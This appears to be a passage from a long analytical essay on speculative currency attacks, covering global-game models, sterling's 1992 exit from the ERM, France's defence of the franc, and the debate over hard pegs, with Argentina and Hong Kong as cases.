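If private readings have a standard deviation of 0.05, β is 400 and the right-hand side is about 50. Public news then satisfies the condition only if its standard deviation is above about 0.14. More precise news can bring back several outcomes, even if it is only about half as accurate as each trader's private reading.

The next table shows what happens if the central bank publishes an estimate of 0.7. The cost of attacking is 0.2, and private readings have a standard deviation of 0.05.

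| Standard deviation of the public estimate | Strongest peg that falls |
|---|---|
| No public estimate | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.006, 0.52 or 0.99 |

In the last row, a peg with a θ of 0.7 may survive or fall, depending on which threshold traders expect one another to use. The argument about the trader at the cutoff no longer works, because someone who reads 0.9 when the published estimate is 0.7 can guess that most other traders have lower readings. The possible shares are therefore no longer equally likely. This trader expects nearly everyone to attack if traders generally attack on any reading up to 1, and almost nobody to attack if they generally hold unless a reading is below zero.

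The middle row shows that even vague public news has a large effect. The central bank's estimate of 0.7 is mildly bad news, because it is below the threshold of 0.80 that applies when no estimate is published. Publishing it raises the threshold to 0.86, so a peg with a θ of 0.83 falls when it would otherwise have survived. Morris and Shin predicted in 2001 that public statements would move markets by more than their content justifies, because each trader also uses them to predict what other traders will do. Schlesinger's interview in September 1992, which every trader could read on the same evening, was this kind of statement.

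In 1998 they had placed more trust in public announcements. They recommended that governments hold the equivalent of a town hall meeting, where everyone hears the same thing and can see everyone else hearing it. They thought the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for the peso worked more because it was so public than because of its size. But the condition above applies to reassuring announcements too, so an announcement precise enough to make everyone hold is also precise enough to allow everyone to attack.

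Transparency is safer if it improves what traders know privately. Heinemann and Illing find that, when all errors within a range are equally likely, more precise private information makes attacks less likely. (This doesn't show up in the simple version, where success always pays the same.)

The effect changes again if traders don't know how far to trust their information. Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, assumes that they then judge each choice by its worst case. Holding the currency is the safe choice because it always pays zero, so uncertainty about the quality of information makes a currency attack less likely. The same uncertainty makes a debt crisis more likely, because a lender's safe choice is to refuse to lend again. Information that everyone knows to be poor makes currency attacks more likely.

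### One large trader

Krugman suspected that a trader like Soros could start a crisis by reputation alone. Corsetti and colleagues tested the idea by adding one large trader to the model, who controls a share λ of the money available for an attack. Many small traders control the rest.

They solve the model when everyone's readings are very precise, but the large trader's are either much more or much less precise than the small traders'. They also compare a large trader who acts at the same time as everyone else with one who moves first, in public. The table shows the strongest peg that the small traders attack when c is 0.2 and the large trader has 30% of the money. Without a large trader, the strongest peg they attack would be 0.80.

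| Large trader's information | Acts unseen | Attacks first, in public | Holds, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 0.86 | Any peg | None |
| Much worse | 0.825 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

A large trader whose trades the others can't see makes only a modest difference. Much of that difference comes from the small traders, who attack stronger pegs because they know a trader with a lot of money might join them. If the large trader had only 10% of the money and poor information, the threshold would stay at 0.80.

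A large trader has a far greater effect when it moves first and in public. If it attacks and small traders believe it knows much more than they do, they ignore their own information and copy it, so any peg that a joint attack could break will fall. The size of the large trader's holdings then makes no difference. A large trader known to be well informed protects the peg completely by publicly staying out.

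If other traders knew in September 1992 that Soros was selling pounds, and thought he was well informed, his influence could have been much greater than you would guess from his reported profit. But Corsetti and colleagues point out that a large trader may prefer to sell quietly, before the price moves. They also note that an investor with large holdings in the country would prefer no attack, and may make one less likely.

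The evidence on the role of large traders in the Asian crisis of 1997 is mixed. An International Monetary Fund study found that hedge funds were at the back of the herd rather than leading it. A later group set up by the Financial Stability Forum could not agree on whether large traders had played a pivotal role.

### When a defence reveals the government's position

According to the formula, a government that uses higher interest rates to raise c from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, explain why the threshold may not fall. The government knows how strong its peg is when it sets the rate. Defending a hopeless peg isn't worthwhile, and a very strong peg doesn't need defending. When the government raises rates, everyone therefore learns at once that the peg's strength is somewhere in between.

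As with other public news, several outcomes become possible. In one, traders ignore the interest rate. Raising it then achieves nothing, so no government does, and the threshold stays at 0.8.

In the others, traders stop attacking if the rate reaches a level they all find convincing. Suppose raising the rate to that level would cost the government 0.4, measured on the same scale as θ, which in this model is also the value of the peg to the government. If private readings have a standard deviation of 0.05, governments with a θ below 0.40 abandon the peg because defending it costs more than it is worth. Those with a θ between 0.40 and about 0.48 raise the rate, and traders don't attack. Those with a higher θ face attacks too small to justify the expense, so they keep the peg without raising the rate.

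The threshold is now 0.4, but traders could equally have settled on a rate that costs the government 0.1 or 0.7. Any threshold between 0 and 0.8 is possible, depending on what traders find convincing. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap. The government controls the interest rate but not how traders interpret it. They find that the trap remains even if each trader sees the rate with a small private error.

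Drazen had also argued that interest rates work by revealing information about the government. In Drazen's account, high rates have a fairly definite meaning, but in this model their meaning depends on what traders expect of one another. This could help explain why high rates have a mixed record as a defence. It also makes the model hard to test, since the same defence of the same peg can succeed or fail.

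### What traders learn when an attack fails

Angeletos and colleagues extended the simple version in 2007 to let speculators try again after a failed attack. Suppose the peg starts with a good reputation, so that before traders take their own readings, they all expect θ to be about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their private readings have a standard deviation of 0.1, and c is 0.2. The first attack then breaks pegs with a θ up to about 0.72, a threshold below 0.8 because of the good reputation.

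If the peg survives, everyone learns that θ is above 0.72, and everyone knows that everyone has learned it. No trader is now certain to attack whatever the others do. The reasoning from the bottom of the scale starts with such traders, so it can't begin. It is therefore always possible that nobody attacks again, and this is the only possible outcome if traders receive no new information.

As traders gather more private information, though, they rely less on the peg's original reputation, and the highest threshold they could use rises towards 0.8. A peg with a θ of 0.75 that survived the first attack can then fall to a second, even though the fundamentals haven't changed. It may also survive, since traders could all keep holding the currency. The fundamentals may determine whether a peg eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks.

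The more aggressive a failed attack was, the more traders learn from it about the peg's strength. A peg that survives even when traders with fairly high readings of its strength attack must be strong, and traders need a lot of new information before another attack is reasonable. Angeletos and colleagues therefore expect quiet periods, when no attack is possible, to alternate with dangerous ones, when an attack may or may not come. A small piece of news can turn a quiet period into a dangerous one.

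In Krugman's account of probing attacks, a government that defeats an attack is safe until conditions get worse, whereas here it is safe only until traders learn enough to doubt it again. The second attack on Sweden, two months after the first, could fit either account, because traders had had time to learn more about the Riksbank and conditions had also worsened as Sweden's competitors devalued.

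Traders learn less from a peg's survival if its strength can change without their seeing it. A government that was strong in September may be weak by November. Traders with very low readings of its strength may then attack regardless of what the others do, as they did the first time.

### Hidden defenders and propaganda

A secret defence can also make several outcomes possible. Lukyanov and Yosifov add a large investor who profits if the peg survives and can secretly spend money to support it. This defender acts only if the peg seems neither hopeless nor safe. If the other traders attack only when their information suggests the peg is very weak, the defender's money can save a wide range of pegs, so defending is often worthwhile. That gives the other traders reason to stay cautious. If they attack more readily, the money can save fewer pegs, and the defender may not act at all.

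They prove that one set of numbers gives exactly three outcomes of this kind. Without a defence, the peg collapses when θ is below about 0.004, 0.044 or 0.081, depending on the outcome. The example is extreme because attacking costs 92% of what success pays, and the defender has as much money as 80% of the traders. The example shows that a hidden defender can bring back several outcomes, but not that this is likely in a real market. If defending costs too much, the defender never acts and the single threshold returns.

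Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, consider propaganda. A government and an opposition leader both know how strong the government is, and both can pay to shift what citizens read. Neither spends anything if the outcome is already clear. When the government is close to collapse, only the opposition leader tries to influence citizens.

This happens because a government on the brink of falling is only just willing to stay in power, so it gains almost nothing by surviving, while the opposition gains the full value of its fall. A government whose ministers would be ruined by defeat has more reason to speak, as Downing Street did the day before Black Wednesday. Lukyanov and Makhmudova also assume that citizens take what they read at face value, which currency traders are unlikely to do when a government denies that it will devalue.

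### Evidence from laboratories and coups

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, had people play coordination games of this kind in a laboratory. In some sessions everyone had the same information about the fundamentals, while in others each player had only a private signal about them. The experimenters also varied the payoffs.

Behaviour was about equally predictable whether or not everyone had the same information. Players with common information also settled on a threshold, attacking on one side of it and holding on the other. If a lack of common knowledge removes the second outcome, behaviour should have been much less predictable in the sessions with common information.

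The kind of information had only a small effect on the threshold. The threshold was closer to the theory's prediction when players had private readings, and common information moved it towards the outcome that pays them most, in which they attack whenever a joint attack would be profitable. In the simple version with c at 0.2, this would be a move from 0.8 towards 1. Sharing information therefore made players somewhat more willing to attack. Changes in the payoffs moved the threshold in the direction the theory predicts.

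These results support the threshold as a forecast more than they support the reasoning behind it. People seem to coordinate on something close to the global-game solution even when, in theory, they could coordinate on almost anything. They may do so without the long chain of reasoning, which in the earlier example had only narrowed the range to 0.49–0.91 after ten rounds.

Later experiments have been less favourable to the theory. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Heinemann that found only limited support for its predictions. In a 2021 experiment by Helland and colleagues, models of people who reason only a few steps ahead often explained behaviour better than the theory did.

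Baker and colleagues apply the theory to coups. People who join a successful coup gain b, and those who join a failed one lose k. Joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is above k / (b + k), the threshold that replaces c. If b is four times k, for example, the threshold is 0.2.

The model distinguishes between how much people would gain from a coup and how hard the government is to overthrow. Coup attempts have become less frequent over time, but the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. Governments may have become stronger, the rewards of a coup may have shrunk, or people's information or ability to coordinate may have changed.

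The single threshold makes this kind of estimation possible because each set of conditions gives one prediction to compare with what happened. But Baker and colleagues assume the single threshold rather than test it. If people in the same conditions could either have joined a coup or stayed at home, Baker and colleagues would attribute any difference in outcome to the strength of the government or the rewards of overthrowing it.

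## Was sterling's exit avoidable?

Britain left the Exchange Rate Mechanism under attack, but that doesn't show that it would have abandoned its peg without one. In the running example with an exit cost of 100, a peg overvalued by 7% and a peg overvalued by 11% both fall when traders attack, so the collapse alone doesn't reveal how large the overvaluation was. Without an attack, the government would have kept the peg overvalued by 7% and abandoned the one overvalued by 11%.

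Britain's exit was not necessarily avoidable just because it would have stayed in the ERM on 16 September if traders had left the pound alone. Even the doomed pegs in Krugman's model would have lasted a little longer without an attack. Better evidence comes from what traders expected beforehand, the state of the British economy, the timing of the selling, and the experience of France, which came under attack next and kept its peg.

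### What traders expected in the summer of 1992

If traders had seen the pound's position getting worse, they would have demanded higher and higher interest to hold it. Rose and Svensson (1994), in *European Exchange Rate Credibility Before the Fall*, looked for this pattern in daily data going back to the start of the European Monetary System. Rose applied the method to sterling in a 1993 Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco newsletter with the same title.

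The method starts from the gap between British and German interest rates, which shows how fast traders expected the pound to fall against the mark. But the pound could also move inside its band without a devaluation, and it tended to drift back towards the middle. Rose and Svensson estimate this drift and subtract it from the gap.

Suppose British interest rates are half a percentage point above German ones and the pound is near its floor. Traders expect the pound to rise 1% over the next three months unless it is devalued, or about 4% a year. Pounds would then earn about 4.5% a year more than marks, so traders would keep holding marks only if they expected devaluation to lower the pound by about that much a year. That is equivalent to a one-in-thirteen chance each month of a 5% devaluation.

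Sterling's unadjusted interest rate gap narrowed almost continuously from October 1990 and widened only in mid-September 1992. The adjusted measure increased when Margaret Thatcher lost the leadership in November 1990 and fell sharply after the Conservatives won the election of April 1992. Early that summer it was negative, so traders who expected any change in the pound's central rate expected a rise. By mid-August it had only returned to its pre-election level. Rose concludes that sterling's credibility was not in reasonable doubt before mid-August. The lira and the franc showed much the same pattern, and even in late summer their measures were no worse than they had sometimes been in the previous five years, when both pegs had held.

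These results support Obstfeld's view more than Krugman's, but Krugman replies that the risk of a self-fulfilling attack should have shown up in interest rates too. Suppose such an attack would bring a 10% devaluation and has a 2% chance in any month. The expected loss is 0.2% a month, so annual British interest rates should be about 2.4 percentage points above German ones long before anyone attacks. Taken at face value, the measure for early summer rules out a risk that large.

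Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff argued that self-fulfilling crises are rare, so traders were right to give them little weight. They saw no shock to the economy or to policy big enough to explain the devaluations, and traders must have thought the devaluations unlikely, since anyone who foresaw them could have made a large profit. Krugman objects that nothing in the models makes self-fulfilling crises rare, particularly if a large trader can profit by causing one. He also thinks the shocks were bigger than Obstfeld and Rogoff allow, because the Danish and French referendums showed how little voters shared their leaders' enthusiasm for a single currency.

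But the dates of those shocks fit sterling's exit badly. Traders kept trusting the pound for more than two months after the Danish vote, and France voted four days after Britain left (although polls had already shown a close race). Rose and Svensson's evidence counts against a slow decline that traders could see, but it can't distinguish a rare trigger from Krugman's explanation, a decline that traders overlooked.

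### Attacks without the usual warning signs

Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz (1994), in *Speculative Attacks on Pegged Exchange Rates*, used monthly data from 22 countries between 1967 and 1992. For each country they combined the change in its exchange rate against the mark with the changes in its interest rates and reserves relative to Germany's, weighting the three so that each varied by the same amount. They counted a month as a crisis if the total was far above average. Because the total included interest rates and reserves, the method also picked up attacks that failed. They then compared economic conditions in crises with those in calm periods.

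Outside the ERM, they found most of the warning signs that first-generation models predict. Countries in crisis had higher inflation, faster credit growth and weaker trade balances than countries in calm periods, and their budget deficits also differed. Inside the ERM, almost all of these signs were missing. Inflation and money growth were lower on average in crises than in calm periods, the opposite of what happens when a government prints too much money.

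Eichengreen and colleagues stop short of concluding that the ERM attacks were self-fulfilling, even though the attacks often came without bad fundamentals. In most models of self-fulfilling attacks, governments loosen policy after giving in, but the researchers found little sign of that in the ERM. They also found that devaluations in the ERM mostly followed bad fundamentals, such as high inflation, fast credit growth, large deficits and weak trade.

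Krugman thinks the study measures the wrong fundamentals. Its variables include inflation, credit, budget deficits and trade, but not unemployment. Whether to defend a peg is a political decision that may depend on how much public patience a government has left, and there are no good statistics on that. He adds that if fundamentals decline slowly, they may show no sudden change when the attack comes. The ERM sample also contained relatively few crises, so a failure to find differences is weaker evidence than it may seem.

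Their index counts August 1992 as a month of attack on the pound, and the peg survived it. This may count against Obstfeld and Rogoff's claim that the September attack would have worked a month earlier, though the selling in August was much lighter than on 16 September.

The index may understate the pressure that month. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that published reserves often leave out a central bank's swaps and other borrowing, and Britain's published figures that autumn did not show either.

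### A slump that Britain could not treat

Krugman's main evidence on 1992 is a set of charts for Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Unemployment was rising in all five, most steeply in Britain and Sweden. European Commission estimates showed output falling well below the level consistent with stable inflation. Inflation was already fairly low and still falling, and public debt had grown quickly in Italy and Sweden. The standard textbook response for all five governments would have been to cut interest rates, but their pegs to the mark prevented it.

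He traces the problem to German reunification. Suppose Germany and France start with identical economies, and reunification then raises interest rates in both. Extra government spending keeps output up in Germany, but France has no such spending, so its output falls. Before long, France has lower inflation than Germany, a smaller budget deficit and a better trade balance, because people in a slump buy fewer imports. Those figures make the franc look like the stronger currency, even though France is the country with a reason to leave.

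This may explain the odd result that ERM crises came with low inflation. A country that had to copy German interest rates during a slump would have both low inflation and a growing wish to devalue. The argument weakens one of the best pieces of evidence for self-fulfilling attacks.

Krugman also has to show that conditions were going to get worse. For Italy, Spain and Sweden, he can point to inflation above Germany's, which made their currencies more overvalued each year. Britain is a harder case because the pound had hardly become more overvalued since it joined the ERM. For Britain, he relies on rising unemployment, a common view among economists and businesspeople that the country had joined at too high a rate, and growing estimates of what German reunification would cost. He also notes that several economists, including himself, had predicted a breakup of the ERM well in advance.

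In a comment on Krugman's paper, Obstfeld points out that any recession looks like a steady decline while it lasts. A few years of data can't show whether things were about to improve. Some of the pressure on Britain turned out to be temporary, since German interest rates fell in 1993. But Britain recovered after leaving the ERM and cutting its own rates much further, so its recovery is a poor guide to how the economy would have done inside.

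In Krugman's model, whether a peg survives can depend solely on the chance that conditions worsen. With the running example's figures, a peg overvalued by 7% can survive if that chance is below about 43%, and must fall if it is higher. Krugman's charts are convincing evidence that Britain had good reason to want to leave, but we can't tell from them whether the chance was 30% or 60%.

### The pound without Schlesinger's interview

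Naef reports a daily pressure index of 1.5 for sterling on Monday 14 September, about the average for the previous twenty trading days. The index was still low on Tuesday, but on Wednesday it was 35 standard deviations above the sample's daily average, which is based on about 3,200 days. The jump came overnight, just after Schlesinger's remarks reached traders. Naef finds no written evidence of any other event in those hours that could have caused it.

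However, a peg can be weak even when the index looks normal, because the index doesn't measure how much more pressure the government would tolerate. In the printing-press example, the peg is bound to fail from the start, but the index would show nothing unusual until the day of the attack. Much of the reading for 16 September also came from the defence itself, since the index counts both the Bank's purchases and the rise in interest rates.

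Naef estimates what would have happened without the interview using a vector autoregression, a statistical model that forecasts several series from their past values and from one another. It includes the pressure on sterling, the dollar's rate against the mark, the gap between British and German interest rates, and the pressure on the French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish currencies. Naef deletes the sterling readings after 15 September, keeps the other data, and uses the model to estimate the missing values for the next twelve days. The forecast shows substantial pressure on the pound, but far less than it actually faced. Naef takes this as a sign that Britain would not have left at that point without the interview.

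The forecast depends on some weak assumptions, and Naef urges caution about it. Pressure on the franc need not cause pressure on the pound, even if the two usually move together. The model also uses what happened to other currencies after 15 September, when the interview and Britain's exit were hurting them. If anything, this probably makes the forecast for the pound too high.

A more serious problem is that the model is fitted to months in which the pound never collapsed. It cannot produce a sudden run, so it would have forecast a fairly calm week whatever was about to happen. Twelve days is also too short a period to show whether Britain would have left in October or the following spring.

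Naef also suggests that the pressure might have eased once France had voted yes. That is doubtful, because France spent heavily to defend the franc for several days after the vote.

Naef, drawing on the historian Harold James, recounts that the British government had already complained in June about "deeply unhelpful" comments by Schlesinger in the Herald Tribune. After the exit, Lamont counted at least five occasions on which senior Bundesbank figures or sources had undermined the pound. None of the earlier remarks broke the peg. By September Italy had devalued the lira and the French vote was days away, so traders were much readier to sell in response to the same kind of comment. The interview probably determined the day Britain left, but it seems to have had that effect only because the peg was already weak.

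### France under the same attack

When Britain left, traders turned to the franc. Naef uses the Bank of England's archives to compare the two defences.

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency spent | About $22 billion on 16 September | About $35 billion from 17 to 25 September |
| Bought back | Not without a large loss | The same amount within 23 trading days |
| Result for the central bank | Loss of nearly $5 billion | Profit of about $215 million |
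| Peg | Abandoned | Kept |

France profited by buying francs when they were cheap and selling them once the price had recovered. Naef calculates the profit on sales of 71.7 billion francs' worth of marks, which was only about $14 billion at the exchange rate implied by the profit figures, so his figure may cover only part of the $35 billion. Even so, France clearly recovered what it had spent.

The $35 billion was also more than the roughly $29 billion France had held in reserves in August, so France probably had to borrow. A defence on this scale needed Germany's help. According to Naef, the Bundesbank never supported the pound beyond what the ERM's rules required, and intervened for it only once, with £809 million on Black Wednesday. It did much more for the franc, because Germany needed France in the system to create a single currency. In exchange, Peter Garber adds in a comment on Krugman's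 paper, the Bundesbank made France tighten its monetary policy, and later it cut its own rates.

The French government also wanted the single currency much more than Britain's did, so in the models' terms it had a higher exit cost. It had a richer lender too, and French voters had just approved the Maastricht Treaty. Because France had all these advantages at once, comparing it with Britain can't show how much its resolve achieved alone. A British government with the same resolve would still have faced a Bundesbank that thought the pound should be devalued.

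### The second attack on the franc

The franc was safe for about ten months, until traders attacked it again in July 1993. The ERM's members responded by widening their bands to 15%. Obstfeld finds it "absolutely inconceivable" that France would have agreed to this without severe speculative pressure.

The wider band took away much of the speculators' advantage. Central banks could now let the franc fall, so traders who kept selling got less and less for their francs, and those who sold at the bottom lost money when it recovered.

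Several economists have used the franc to test for self-fulfilling attacks. *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling? A Test* (Jeanne, 1997) builds a model in which a peg has only one possible outcome until its fundamentals pass a certain point, after which expectations can also bring it down. Fitting the model to the crisis of 1992 and 1993, Jeanne found "some evidence" of self-fulfilling speculation. *Was the French Franc Crisis a Sunspot Equilibrium?* (Jeanne and Masson) compares models with and without sunspots. The model with sunspots followed the bursts of speculation more closely and better explained how fundamentals affected traders' fears of devaluation.

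A model that can jump between outcomes has more freedom to follow sudden movements in the data, so we would expect it to fit better even if sunspots played no part. Tarashev (2003), in *Currency Crises and the Informational Role of Interest Rates*, makes a more specific objection by letting the interest rate in Morris and Shin's model respond to what traders buy and sell. Everyone can see the rate, but the same rate can go with heavy or light selling, so traders who see only the rate can't tell how many others are attacking. Under some conditions the model then has a single outcome, even though other public news brings back several. A small change in the fundamentals can then make interest rates jump, which Jeanne and Masson would count as a sunspot.

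The second attack also fits Krugman's account of probing. France had shown in 1992 that it would accept serious economic harm to defend the franc, and traders didn't attack again until conditions had worsened. As Krugman notes, French unemployment kept rising. But Obstfeld's argument about the franc is more convincing. He points out that the franc came back close to its old rate when the government was free to let it fall, which Krugman's account doesn't easily explain.

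The French case therefore shows that resolve can save an exchange rate, at least with a strong ally. But resolve didn't prevent a second attack, after which the French government kept the rate and gave up the narrow band. Eichengreen and colleagues pointed out that if bad fundamentals had caused the attacks, Europe could return to narrow bands once its economies recovered, but if the attacks were self-fulfilling, narrow bands would be unsafe however well governments behaved.

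Britain might have stayed in the system if it had held on until the bands were widened in August 1993. The pound could then have fallen to 15% below its central rate, or about 2.51 marks, without leaving. That is almost 10% lower than the floor it broke in 1992. But Britain would have had to accept eleven more months of interest rates set largely by Germany, and its government had struggled to agree on a two-point rise. Britain could probably have avoided leaving on 16 September, but it seems much less likely that it could have lasted until the following August.

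### Evidence that could separate the positions

Eichengreen and Wyplosz (1993) compared the two kinds of model within months of the crisis, and economists still haven't settled which fits it better. Much of the evidence they have used fits both, but some other kinds of evidence would help more in choosing between them.

Interest rates on loans of different lengths can help show whether traders expected sterling's exit. If they had seen a collapse coming a year ahead, the cost of borrowing pounds for a year should have risen while the cost for a month stayed low. A sudden loss of trust would have raised both together. Rose says in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's newsletter that loans of different lengths gave similar results for sterling, which points towards a sudden change.

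Records of who sold, like the daily ones Garber used for Mexico, could help too. They might show whether British banks and companies were already selling sterling before the interview, or whether almost everyone sold in the hours after it. Surveys taken at the time could also have shown why traders sold. A trader who thinks the government is about to devalue anyway can ignore what other traders will do, while one who joins a self-fulfilling attack has to expect others to join.

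The most valuable evidence would show how high ministers were willing to raise interest rates to defend the pound, and for how long. If government papers showed that ministers would already have refused to go above 12% in June, an attack then would probably have succeeded. The pound would therefore have spent the whole summer in the crisis zone without falling, which is what Krugman says a self-fulfilling crisis requires. If ministers would have accepted months of 15% rates in June but not in September, then traders attacked soon after they first could have won, as Krugman's theory predicts. But the papers may not settle this, because ministers never had to choose in June and may not have known what they would have done.

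## Does making exit harder prevent attacks?

John Major's government could decide on its own to leave the Exchange Rate Mechanism within a day, and currency traders knew it. An obvious remedy is to take that freedom away. If a government writes its exchange rate into law, or gives up its own currency, traders have less reason to bet that it will change its mind. Many economists drew this lesson from the crises of the 1990s, though they disagreed about how widely it applied.

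### The case against the middle

Exchange rate arrangements run from free floating to sharing another country's currency. A currency board is just short of a shared currency. It issues local money only against foreign reserves, at a rate usually set by law. Economists call currency boards and shared currencies hard pegs. Soft pegs, or intermediate regimes, fall between hard pegs and floating. They are ordinary pegs, bands like those of the ERM, and crawling pegs, which a government moves by small regular steps.

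By the late 1990s many economists thought that once money moved freely across borders, only the two extremes could last: a floating exchange rate or a firm commitment such as a common currency. Frankel (1999), in *No single currency regime is right for all countries*, traces the idea to Barry Eichengreen's 1994 work. Eichengreen (2008), in *Exchange Rate Regimes and Capital Mobility*, credits Alexander Swoboda, who proposed it in 1986. In *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates*, Obstfeld and Rogoff found "little, if any, comfortable middle ground" between floating and a common currency. They could name only six major economies with open capital markets that had kept a fixed rate for five years or more.

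Fischer (2001) made the best-known statement of the case in *Exchange Rate Regimes*, while he was second in command at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He noted that every big emerging-market crisis since 1994, from Mexico to Turkey, had involved some kind of peg, while countries without one, such as South Africa, had avoided that sort of crisis. He blamed the exit option, arguing that politicians who are free to change the rate will probably do so when the short-run benefits seem to outweigh the costs.

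Fischer admitted that supporters of the idea, himself included, "probably have exaggerated their point for dramatic effect". His narrower claim was that countries open to capital flows can sustain only very hard pegs, and he allowed exceptions even to that. The Netherlands and Austria had kept pegs to the mark without a currency board for years before they joined the euro, because they had shown that they would always put the peg first.

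He also saw a danger in pegs that people trust. Firms that don't expect a devaluation have no reason to insure against one, so they borrow in foreign currency, and a collapse then does far more damage. There is also no good time to leave the peg, because the government sees no need to when the currency is strong and fears making things worse when it is weak.

### Two replies

Frankel thought the argument went too far. It relies on the "impossible trinity", the principle that a country can't combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of money and its own monetary policy. But the principle still allows a country to have half of two of them. A central bank could absorb half of every change in demand for its currency by buying or selling the currency, and let the exchange rate absorb the other half.

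Frankel suggested that intermediate regimes had also failed so often because they were hard to check. A trader can tell immediately whether a government is keeping a simple dollar peg, but needs a surprisingly long run of daily prices to tell whether it is keeping a band around a crawling rate against a secret basket of currencies. Several of the countries in crisis had used such arrangements. Frankel also pointed out that even a shared currency can end, as it did when the Czechs and Slovaks separated theirs.

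Calvo and Reinhart (2002), in *Fear of Floating*, disputed the evidence that governments were moving to either hard pegs or free floats. They examined exchange rates, reserves and interest rates under 154 arrangements, and found that most governments that said they floated did not. Their currencies mostly behaved like pegs that people didn't believe in. Fischer accepted the finding but didn't think it weakened his argument, since a government can care about its exchange rate without promising to defend a particular one.

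### What governments chose

The prediction largely held in rich countries. Eichengreen found that by 2006 Denmark was the only advanced country still running a soft peg, mainly because so many others had adopted the euro. In emerging markets, the share of intermediate regimes fell from 77% in 1990 to 41% in 2006, but by then the decline had slowed and even reversed. He projected that if the trends continued, about 40% of all countries would still have intermediate regimes twenty years later.

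In *Exchange Rate Systems, Surveillance, and Advice*, Fischer (2008) considered the two-corner view fundamentally correct for industrial and emerging economies with open capital accounts. A year later, the IMF (2009) published a list of economic ideas in and out of fashion that put the view under "out".

The Bundesbank's *Global exchange rate arrangements and monetary policy framework* (2025) reproduces the IMF's classification for April 2023. The first row of the table gives Frankel's figures for comparison.

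| | Hard pegs | In between | Floating |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | 45 | 93 | 47 |
| April 2023, as the IMF counts now | 26 | 105 | 63 |
| April 2023, counted roughly as in 1999 | 60 | 91 | 43 |

The last two rows differ because the IMF now lists the 20 euro countries as floating, since the euro floats, and 14 African countries with a shared currency tied to the euro as ordinary pegs. In 1999 it classified countries that shared a currency as having hard pegs. By the 1999 method, the middle fell from 50% of countries to 47% in 24 years. The comparison is rough, because the IMF has also changed how it distinguishes managed floats from free ones, but the middle clearly hasn't vanished. *Exchange Arrangements Entering the Twenty-First Century*, by Ilzetzki, Reinhart and Rogoff, uses its own classification of 194 countries and territories and finds that regimes with limited flexibility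 were still the majority in 2016.

Many countries have soft pegs, but any given peg may not last. According to the IMF's *Annual Report on Exchange Arrangements and Exchange Restrictions 2021* (2022), the share of soft pegs rose from 42.9% in 2013 to 47.7% in 2021, but the IMF reclassified 30 countries in 2021 alone, mostly into or among soft pegs. Hard pegs rarely changed. More recently, Basis Point Insight's *IMF Reclassifies India’s Exchange-Rate Regime as “Crawl-like arrangement”* (2025) reports that the IMF moved India from one kind of soft peg to another in November 2025. Frankel seems to have been right that governments can keep regimes between a hard peg and a free float, and Fischer seems to have been right that they seldom defend a particular rate for long under such regimes.

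Even so, fixed rates have become more stable. Bleaney and Tian (2017), in *Are Fixed Exchange Rates Still a Mirage?*, compared 1980–99 with 2000–16. Among fixed rates that did not give way to a float, the chance of a devaluation or other change in the rate fell from about 11% a year to 4.5%, which they attribute to lower inflation. The chance that a fixed rate would give way to a float hardly changed, at about 5% a year in both periods. Countries that were more open to capital flows were no more likely to change their rates, which counts against the view that pegs cannot last when capital moves freely.

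These counts can't show the effect of making exit harder, because governments choose their own exchange-rate arrangements. A country with a hard peg may already have had a stronger reason to keep its rate fixed. Individual cases show more clearly what happens when traders attack a hard peg.

### Argentina writes its peg into law

In 1991, after inflation of more than 2,000% in each of the two previous years, Argentina passed the Convertibility Law. It fixed the currency at one to the dollar, required the central bank to back the money it issued with reserves, and allowed only Congress to change the rate. Inflation almost disappeared. Argentines came to treat the two currencies as interchangeable, and by 2001 most bank deposits and loans were in dollars.

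The peso's peg to the dollar survived a run on Argentine banks in 1995, set off by Mexico's devaluation. It came under greater strain from 1998, when the economy went into recession. Brazil devalued in January 1999, and the dollar rose, taking the peso with it. Since the peso couldn't fall against the dollar, Argentine wages and prices had to fall instead, which is slow and painful. On 6 January 2001, Fischer said in New Orleans that this adjustment was under way, and that a country with Argentina's history might well be willing to endure it. Argentina's Congress ended the peg on 6 January 2002.

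The attack came mainly from ordinary depositors. A currency board holds dollars against the cash it has issued but not against bank deposits, which in Argentina were several times as large. People who feared a devaluation, a default or a freeze on their accounts took their dollars out, and each withdrawal made a freeze more likely. Banks lost about a fifth of their deposits during 2001, including more than $3.6 billion in the last three days of November. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. The IMF then withheld a loan, riots broke out, and the president resigned on 20 December. His successor defaulted on the government's bonds within days.

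By the middle of 2002 the peso had lost more than two-thirds of its value. A firm that earned pesos and owed a million dollars needed over three million pesos to repay its debt. The government tried to soften this by converting dollar bank loans into pesos at the old rate of one to one. But it converted dollar deposits at 1.40 pesos to the dollar, so the banks owed more than they were owed, and the government had to give them bonds to cover the gap. Output fell by about 11% that year, and more than half the population was living in poverty.

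The law made abandoning the peg costly, and that probably preserved it through years of recession that would have ended an ordinary peg. But Congress had passed the law and could repeal it, so exit remained possible. Much of the cost of leaving came from dollar debts that people had taken on because they trusted the law, and those debts also made any doubt about the peg dangerous to the banks.

Argentina's three years of visible decline fit Krugman's account of a doomed peg better than Obstfeld's account of a self-fulfilling crisis, although the run surely made the peg collapse sooner. By April 2023 the IMF classified Argentina's exchange rate regime as a crawling peg, which is again between a hard peg and a free float.

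### Hong Kong buys its own stock market

Frankel noted in 1999 that the favourite examples of currency board enthusiasts were Argentina and Hong Kong. Hong Kong had kept its dollar at about 7.80 to the US dollar since 1983. When its monetary authority buys Hong Kong dollars, it keeps them out of circulation, so heavy selling of the currency automatically raises interest rates, as happened in October 1997.

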